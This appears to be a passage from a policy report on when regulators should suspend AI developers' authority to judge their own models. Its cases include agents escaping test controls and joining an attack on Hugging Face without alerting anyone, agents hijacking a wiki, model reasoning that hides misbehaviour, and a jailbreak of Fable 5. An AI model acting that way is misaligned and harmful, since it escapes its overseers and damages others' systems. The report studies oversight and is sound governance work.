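Dishonesty is the best reason for revocation. A regulator sees only a small part of what a developer does and has to take the rest on trust. If a developer invents one test result, the regulator has to doubt all the others, and a more secure test environment won't fix that. Correcting an earlier account should not count as dishonesty. Anthropic first reported three incidents and later four, and a regulator that treated this correction as a lie would discourage other companies from correcting their own reports.

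A developer that writes its own rules can choose rules it is able to follow, so it has less excuse for breaking them. The regulator should look for a serious failure that happens again after the company knew about the first one. Simply counting breaches would penalize companies with better frameworks, because a company with 50 detailed rules will probably break more of them than a company with five vague ones. The regulator should also judge each breach by the rules in force when it happened, so that a company gains nothing by deleting a rule it has just broken.

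The loss of independent checks can justify action before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a chief executive replaces the head of the company's safety panel a week after the panel advised against a release. The next model may be safe, but the new head is less likely to object if it isn't. An outside reviewer could do the panel's job until the company appoints people the chief executive can't dismiss.

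Even a careful and honest developer can lose the ability to judge its models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra found that the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. A developer that relied mainly on reading such reasoning to catch cheating would need a new method, or help from an outsider who had one. The regulator should narrow the self-regulatory authority of every developer using the same outdated method to the same extent, since none of them has misbehaved. But if nobody has a method that works, the regulator can't judge the model any better than the developer can, and should instead limit what the model is allowed to do.

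A near miss can teach investigators as much as a disaster if they find out why it wasn't worse. The incident is partly evidence in the company's favour if its safeguards stopped the agent, rather than the company being lucky that the agent had finished its task. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know whether that is right, but it would be foolish to ignore such an incident just because it killed no one.

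Refusing access deserves a heavy sanction because the regulator can't establish most of the other grounds without access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public data leaves out useful but sensitive evidence, such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether an agent deceived people, whether its training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

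OpenAI gave its outside investigators much less than that. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at the company's premises. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI was free to set those limits on an investigation it had requested, but if a regulator is deciding whether a developer ignored warnings in May, the developer shouldn't be able to choose which dates are examined.

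### Harm with or without fault

Proving fault takes time, and the company holds most of the evidence. METR acknowledged in The Decoder that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months. If a regulator had to wait for the result, the dangerous tests might continue in the meantime.

Harm alone, however, is a poor measure of carelessness. Suppose a careful developer runs 1,000 hazardous tests, each with a 0.1% chance of a break-out, and a careless developer runs 50 tests, each with a 1% chance. The careful developer is more likely to have at least one break-out (63% versus 39%). A rule that revoked authority after any break-out would therefore punish the careful developer more often and give both a reason to test less.

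Still, the careful developer's 1,000 tests put the public at more risk overall. Harm alone should therefore justify a short suspension, which protects people while investigators work. The regulator should have to prove fault before it withdraws authority for longer over the same incident.

Australia's government is considering making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm if its model then engages in harmful conduct, Information Age reports. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australian police have not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare breach and say they have received no formal report of a crime.

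Burke's remark points to a difficulty in defining fault. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack and didn't do enough about them. Anthropic seems to have had no warnings, partly because it wasn't watching closely. It acknowledges that it would have helped to monitor its evaluations in real time and to check beforehand that they were sealed off from the internet. If fault meant only ignoring warnings, a developer could avoid it by monitoring less, so fault also has to include failing to look for problems.

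A developer should also answer for its contractors, or it could avoid responsibility by paying someone else to run its riskiest tests. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and a regulator should take the same view.

### Does punishment discourage reporting?

Services Australia apparently did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. If both companies had expected to lose their authority over what they found, their lawyers might have advised them to search less thoroughly.

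Some invented figures show how much protection a developer needs before it will report an incident. Suppose a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, and discovery would cost the developer $400 million. Hiding it then has an expected cost of $80 million, so a developer that cares only about money will report the incident if reporting costs less than that. It doesn't need complete immunity, but it will stay silent if the regulator imposes the full $400 million on developers that come forward.

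A law could promise that a developer's prompt report of its own failure would not by itself lead to revocation. The regulator could still suspend the activity involved and use evidence from other sources. The promise should not cover lies, deliberate breaches or a failure that the developer has reported before. The FAA generally didn't penalise violations that Boeing reported itself, and some faults recurred.

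Rules that protect companies for reporting incidents promptly should also require them to look for incidents. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid missing it by never reviewing its logs. Anthropic reported its breaches within a week of finding them, but the earliest had happened about three months before. OpenAI told no one in Australia about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days after recording it, so it would have lost the protection under any reasonable deadline.

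OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, sets up a voluntary system that lets any employee flag cases in which a model violates its instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI set no timetable for complex cases and would have classed the Hugging Face incident as one. The system therefore has no time limit for the cases where speed matters most.

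Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately. If the company keeps to this, it would solve most of the problem seen in the Medicare case. The law could require the same of every developer, with a short notice to the regulator in the first day or two and the details later.

### "Material", "systematic" and "significant"

Lawmakers often limit the grounds for revocation with words such as "material", "systematic" and "significant", as California did in the first version of its law on verifiers. Without such words, a regulator could revoke a developer's authority because of a wrong date on a form. Because every large company makes small mistakes, officials could then threaten any developer they disliked.

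A developer can also use the same words to excuse itself. In the spring, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and the company knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report described in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may have been a fair reading of its own criteria, but outsiders couldn't challenge the decision because they didn't know about it.

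A vague word is mainly a loophole when the developer decides what it means. If the regulator decides and has to give reasons that a court can review, the word becomes ordinary discretion. A law can also make each word clearer:

- "Material" should limit the ground of false statements only for honest mistakes. A deliberate lie to the regulator should count even if it concerns something small.
- "Systematic" would be clearer as "repeated after the company knew". Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reasonably says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Within one company, though, three warnings in six weeks should be enough to require action.
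- "Significant" needs examples that always count, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, so a law that covered only significant damage might have missed it.

### Applying the grounds

The table applies the six grounds as if they had been law in 2026, using only what is publicly known.

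| Ground | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | No evidence, but OpenAI has not released the full logs | No evidence | No evidence |
| Repeated failure to follow its own rules | Unclear: OpenAI has not said how it classified the models or whether the required safeguards were in place | Unclear: the rules for that run are not public | Unclear: it is not known whether its rules required a check for internet access |
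| Lost independence | Unclear: it is not known whether anyone felt pressure to keep the tests running | Unclear: it is not known who chose when to notify | No evidence |
| Outdated methods | Met: agents got past the controls through previously unknown flaws | Probably met: OpenAI missed the breach for weeks | Partly met: monitoring failed, but the cause was an ordinary misconfiguration |
| Serious harm or near miss | Met | Met as a near miss | Met |
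| Refusal or late reporting | Unclear: OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but limited the outside investigation and withheld logs from members of Congress | Met: at least 29 days late | Not met on the known dates |

The gaps for the Hugging Face attack come largely from a letter by Representative Greg Casar (2026), which lists the questions OpenAI had not answered by 2 September, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had shared information with any government agency. Casar also notes that about 1,200 agents used the message board, about 700 joined the attack, and none of them alerted a human.

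Based on the published facts, a regulator could have suspended OpenAI's right to approve its own cyber test environments on 5 July, if anyone had told it about the compromised server. The tests restarted two days later, so a suspension might have prevented the attack. After the attack, the regulator could have narrowed the right for longer, because OpenAI had missed several warnings. To go further, the regulator would need to know whether OpenAI broke its own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company detects critical safety incidents and reports them to outsiders. If those rules applied at the time, the regulator could compare them with what staff did.

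The Medicare breach supports a different sanction. OpenAI's worst failure there was its slow and badly addressed notice, so it could lose the right to decide alone which incidents to report. An outside reviewer could read its incident log and notify governments directly. The regulator could not count this breach among the warnings OpenAI ignored in July, because the company appears to have found it only during its later review.

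Anthropic's incidents would justify a short suspension of its cyber evaluations, which the company had already halted on its own. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic now says outside partners must meet certain requirements before running unreleased models without safeguards. A regulator could narrow the company's authority by checking for itself whether partners meet those requirements.

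Nothing published so far would justify revoking either company's authority. The answer to one of Casar's open questions could change that for OpenAI. He asks about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, which no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied when he wrote. An accidental disconnection would be another security failure, but if managers knew about it and told a regulator that the monitoring was working, the regulator would have good reason to revoke OpenAI's authority.

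## What procedure should a suspension follow?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, though it had received no written reasons. Before suspending a developer's authority to regulate itself, a regulator should normally give its reasons, share its evidence and hear the developer. In an emergency it can act first, but its order should lapse within weeks unless someone outside the investigation confirms it.

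### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it to defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way to get past the safeguards, while stress-testing Fable that week.

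On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't describe. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

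Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not why Anthropic needed one. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, Americans lost access to the models too.

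David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's reasons on social media the next day. He said the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic had called the jailbreak narrow in a statement the day before, saying that a user had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and Fable had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

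Anthropic's later tests mostly support its account. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention, but every other model the company tested could do the same. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government does not appear to have published Amazon's report. Officials also had reason to worry, three days after the launch, that the same trick might unlock something worse.

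The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to "reevaluate" the decision if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

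The order stopped two products but did not suspend Anthropic's authority to regulate itself. The company still set its own danger thresholds and judged its own tests, and its other models stayed on sale. It later promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, but did not promise them a veto.

### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but it had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

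The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted foreign nationals from every country but cited a regulation on military intelligence users in only a few, including Russia and China. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers a person who types a question and reads the answer, because that person never receives the model. Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers to enormous numbers of questions.

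Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but wants Congress to set proper standards and define a process. Export law provides very little process. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies must treat people and companies. The exemption covers the act's protections for licence holders and its rules on court review. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, concluded that a similar exemption in an older export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable".

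Courts can still hear some claims that officials exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform around Fable and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

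A week later the government lifted the order, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. In an earlier dispute over export licences, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had agreed to stop refusing its applications. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims by early December. A government can therefore impose such an order, negotiate for a few weeks and withdraw it before any judge examines the evidence.

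The new export rule that Commerce published in November does not appear to set a procedure for suspending a model. It mainly restricts how Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad. It also deletes an unenforced Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule creates another power to send "is informed" letters, and questions whether Commerce has the legal authority for all of the rule.

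### Existing rights in American and European law

The APA's rule on licences would be a better starting point. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify doing so. It must also give the holder a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

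The act defines a licence broadly enough to include almost any permission from an agency, but AI developers don't need permission to judge their own models. Congress would have to require that permission before the act's rules on licences could apply.

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models procedural rights from an older product safety regulation. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the developer can challenge it. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

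| | APA rule on licences | EU AI Act | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | The facts or conduct at issue | The exact grounds | None |
| Time to respond first | Enough to show or achieve compliance | At least 10 working days | Hours of talks, then 90 minutes, according to Anthropic's source |
| When the authority can act first | Wilful violations, or if public health, interest or safety requires it | Urgent risks to health, safety or other protected interests | Whenever Commerce sends a letter |
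| Hearing after an urgent order | No date in this rule | As soon as possible | Talks, with no set date |
| Court review | Usually available | Available | Outside the APA's normal rules |

### An ordinary suspension, step by step

The notice should identify the rule the developer may have broken, the evidence, and the authority it could lose. The evidence should be specific enough for the developer to check its records the same day, such as "On 3 May the filter let through 45 of 250 requests for help with attacks, but you reported three". A general charge like "inadequate cyber safeguards" would give it almost nothing to check. If part of the evidence is secret, the regulator can show that part to company employees with security clearance and give the company a summary.

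The developer also needs the underlying evidence, because it may know something the regulator doesn't. Anthropic could run Amazon's test on other models only because it had the details, and that comparison became its main argument. The regulator should hand over raw logs and the exact method of any outside test, but it can remove the name of an employee who reported the problem. In return, a developer that challenges an outside test should have to produce its own records of similar tests, including the failures.

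A cure period gives the developer time to correct the fault before it loses anything. According to Sacks, Anthropic had a chance to fix the flaw and refused. But the company needed much longer than an afternoon to train and test a new filter, so it could meet a 90-minute deadline only by withdrawing the models. A cure period should be roughly as long as the repair takes, perhaps two or three weeks for a filter. The regulator can restrict the faulty part in the meantime.

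Some violations, such as lying about a safety filter, don't deserve a cure period because the developer can't undo them. The APA's exception for wilful violations covers such lies, but American courts disagree about what counts as wilful. Some include careless disregard for the law, while others require intent or gross neglect of a known duty. An AI statute should define the word, since a developer that never looked at its test logs would be wilful under the first reading but perhaps not under the second.

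If the developer disputes the facts or fails to fix the problem, it should get a hearing, which can be simpler than a criminal trial. Each side could submit its test results and spend a day questioning the other's experts, in private if the details could help an attacker. The hearing officer should then publish the reasons for the decision, leaving out those details.

The investigator should not also be the judge. Someone who has spent a month building a case will find it hard to admit that the case is weak. In formal hearings, the APA bars an agency's investigators from helping to decide the same case, but this rule doesn't apply to the agency's head. An AI statute could give the decision to an administrative law judge, an agency official who holds hearings. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) lets the commerce secretary appoint such judges, but Lutnick didn't need one for the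 Fable order. His department imposed the restriction, judged the repair and lifted the restriction.

An independent hearing officer matters more if the government already has a quarrel with the developer. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic had sued. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export order, according to Fortune (2026), but Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. An independent officer would protect the developer from retaliation and an honest regulator from being suspected of it.

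A developer that loses should be able to appeal to a court, but the suspension should stay in force unless a judge pauses it. Appeals to the EU's courts work this way. The college accreditor ACICS, by contrast, kept its recognition for 13 months while it appealed, and an AI developer could release several models in that time.

The suspension order should also set conditions for the developer to get its authority back. Lutnick's first letter set none. When he lifted the order, he posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Another developer in the same position still wouldn't know what it had to achieve.

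Anthropic says its new filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That is a useful repair, but it would be a poor test for lifting a suspension. The test should use new variations of the method that the developer hasn't seen. The regulator should also measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would pass any test made up only of dangerous requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its new filter stops more routine coding work than the old one did.

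### Emergency suspension

A regulator sometimes can't wait ten working days for the developer to respond, such as when an agent has just escaped from a test and the developer plans to repeat the test the next day.

To suspend authority without a hearing, the regulator should have to show a specific way in which serious harm could happen before an ordinary hearing could be held, and explain why a narrower order wouldn't prevent it. A log of the escape and an unchanged test schedule would justify stopping that kind of test, but not taking away the developer's right to judge biological risk. A well-aimed order also has to let the developer fix the problem. The Fable order excluded Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could keep out some of the researchers needed for the fix.

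A regulator could adapt the criteria that Anthropic and several partners are drafting to score jailbreaks. The criteria would cover how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the method in Amazon's report would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code.

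These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models, helped draft them. A public body should decide what score justifies an emergency order. Otherwise, the companies would decide when someone could overrule them.

The Supreme Court has accepted suspensions before a hearing if a prompt hearing follows. In 1979 it ruled that New York could suspend a harness-racing trainer's licence for 15 days without a prior hearing after his horse failed a drug test, but that the state violated the Constitution by not guaranteeing him a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. In 1988 the Court accepted a law that could make a suspended bank official wait 90 days for a decision, partly because a grand jury had already charged him with a crime.

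Aviation law sets short, exact deadlines for reviewing emergency suspensions. If the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days of the request and decide the full appeal within 60 days. AI developers could have the same right, provided the reviewer had technical experts available at short notice.

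An emergency order should also have an end date. The SEC can stop trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing. In the 1970s it renewed one such order repeatedly for about a year. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing an order on the same facts. The Court decided the case even though the suspension had already ended, because short orders might otherwise escape review every time. Legion could make that argument about the Fable order.

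For AI, 30 days would probably be long enough to collect logs, repeat a test and hold a hearing. The order should then lapse unless the hearing officer has confirmed it, and the regulator should need new facts to issue another. A developer might try to outlast the order by withholding its logs, so the officer should be able to extend the order by one day for each day of delay the developer causes.

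### Wrongful suspension and delay

A regulator that acts too soon may stop useful work for nothing, and one that waits may allow a disaster. Suppose the suspected danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, carrying on causes expected harm *D* each day that a suspension would have prevented. The suspension itself costs the developer and its customers *S* a day. The regulator should suspend while it investigates if

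$$p \times D > S$$

Suppose that *D* is $50 million. If stopping one kind of cyber test costs $2 million a day, a 4% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify the order. If the order switches off a popular model and costs $40 million a day, the chance has to be above 80%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator needs much better evidence to withdraw a product than to stop a test.

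*D* includes only the harm that the suspension would prevent, and the two sides in the Fable case disagreed mainly about how much that was. Removing Fable would barely have slowed attackers down if they could get the same help from GPT-5.5, but it might have prevented a great deal of harm if the jailbreak had unlocked the abilities that only Mythos had.

The formula also lets an official justify almost any suspension by imagining a large enough disaster, because even a tiny *p* multiplied by an enormous *D* can exceed *S*. The regulator should therefore have to produce evidence about how the harm would happen, such as a log or a repeatable test, but shouldn't need to prove that the harm is likely. A 4% chance of harm could be an excellent reason to pause a test for a week, even though it would be a weak basis for a punishment.

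Quick review reduces the cost of mistakes. At $40 million a day, a wrongful suspension of 18 days costs the developer $720 million. If a reviewer lifted the same order after seven days, the longest the aviation rule allows for the first review, the cost would be $280 million. American law rarely lets a company recover revenue lost to a mistaken regulatory order, so quick review is usually the developer's main protection.

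Delaying a suspension does the most harm when the developer is about to do something irreversible. A developer whose release is wrongly postponed can go ahead a week later, but nobody can take back published weights. The regulator should therefore need less evidence to postpone such a release than to interrupt a service that it could switch off later.

### A timetable for a hidden test

Suppose a statute requires developers to have a licence to judge their own cyber tests. A developer tests a new filter with 250 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the filter lets 45 through. The manager in charge deletes the bad results and reports three failures to the regulator. The developer releases the model, and a month later an employee finds the original log.

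| Day | What happens | Who approves new releases on cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The employee sends the log to the regulator | The developer |
| 1 | The regulator demands the developer's own copy and orders it to preserve all records | The developer, but its board holds back new releases |
| 2 | The two logs match, and the regulator issues an emergency order with written reasons | The regulator |
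| 4 | The developer has received the evidence and must decide whether to challenge the emergency | The regulator |
| 9 | A hearing officer rules on any challenge | The regulator, unless the challenge succeeds |
| 25 | The officer holds a full hearing | The regulator |
| 32 | The officer confirms the suspension until at least day 182; without that decision, the emergency order would lapse | The regulator |
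| 62 | The time for an appeal to a court runs out | The regulator, unless a judge pauses the suspension |
| 90 | Outside experts finish rechecking the developer's cyber tests from the past year | The regulator |
| 120 | The developer applies for restoration and begins a trial period | The regulator |
| 182 | The officer restores the developer's authority or explains in writing what is still missing | The developer, if it has passed |

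The developer gets no cure period before the suspension because the manager acted deliberately. It has three weeks between receiving the evidence and the hearing, which is longer than the European minimum. It might use that time to show that the manager acted alone and that its executives helped uncover the truth. If the executives had known what the manager was doing, the officer should revoke the authority on day 32, and the developer would have no right to apply again on day 120.

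To regain its authority, the developer must correct the false report and send raw results to the regulator automatically. The outside experts must also find no other hidden failures. During the trial period, the developer and an outside assessor judge the same tests separately, and the regulator compares their conclusions before either has seen the other's. The order issued on day 32 should state these conditions so that the regulator can't add new ones on day 181.

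From day 2 the regulator decides whether new models are safe enough on cyber risk, with help from an outside assessor that the developer pays for but doesn't choose. The developer still judges other risks. The regulator should have 30 days to examine each model. If it misses that deadline, the developer should be able to ask the hearing officer to order a decision. A missed deadline shouldn't count as approval, since that would let dangerous models through whenever the regulator was short of staff, or as refusal, since that would reward the regulator for being slow.

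The regulator should approve or reject the safeguards but should not choose a company's customers. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos in stages, it also approved the organisations that could use it. It had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way. Sam Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", Reuters reported. Limiting a powerful hacking tool to experienced defenders can be sensible, but a regulator that does this should publish the criteria and let any organisation that meets them apply.

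Models already in use can stay on the market after day 2 if their test results are honest, because the suspension concerns the developer's right to judge its tests. The model with the faulty filter needs a separate order. Since the Fable case, Anthropic has sent blocked requests from Fable to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. Until this developer repairs the filter, a regulator could order it to do the same with every request that involves finding or exploiting software flaws, which most customers would hardly notice.

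The developer should still warn its customers on day 2, telling them which functions will change and which older model will take over. Companies that had built Fable into their own systems risked interruptions even if all their staff were American, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. There is also the problem of how long the developer's existing models can stay on the market without a new check, and much the same problem arises when a verifier loses its recognition.

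If the developer has already released the model's weights, the order can achieve far less. People who have downloaded them can remove the filter and keep running the model, whatever happens to the developer's licence. American export rules are unlikely to help because, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, they exempt widely disseminated software. The regulator can still stop the developer from publishing a new version, ask hosting sites to remove the files, and privately warn the organisations most exposed to attack before it publishes the failed test. A developer that plans to release a model's weights should therefore have to send the regulator its raw test logs several weeks beforehand, when a suspension could still prevent the release.
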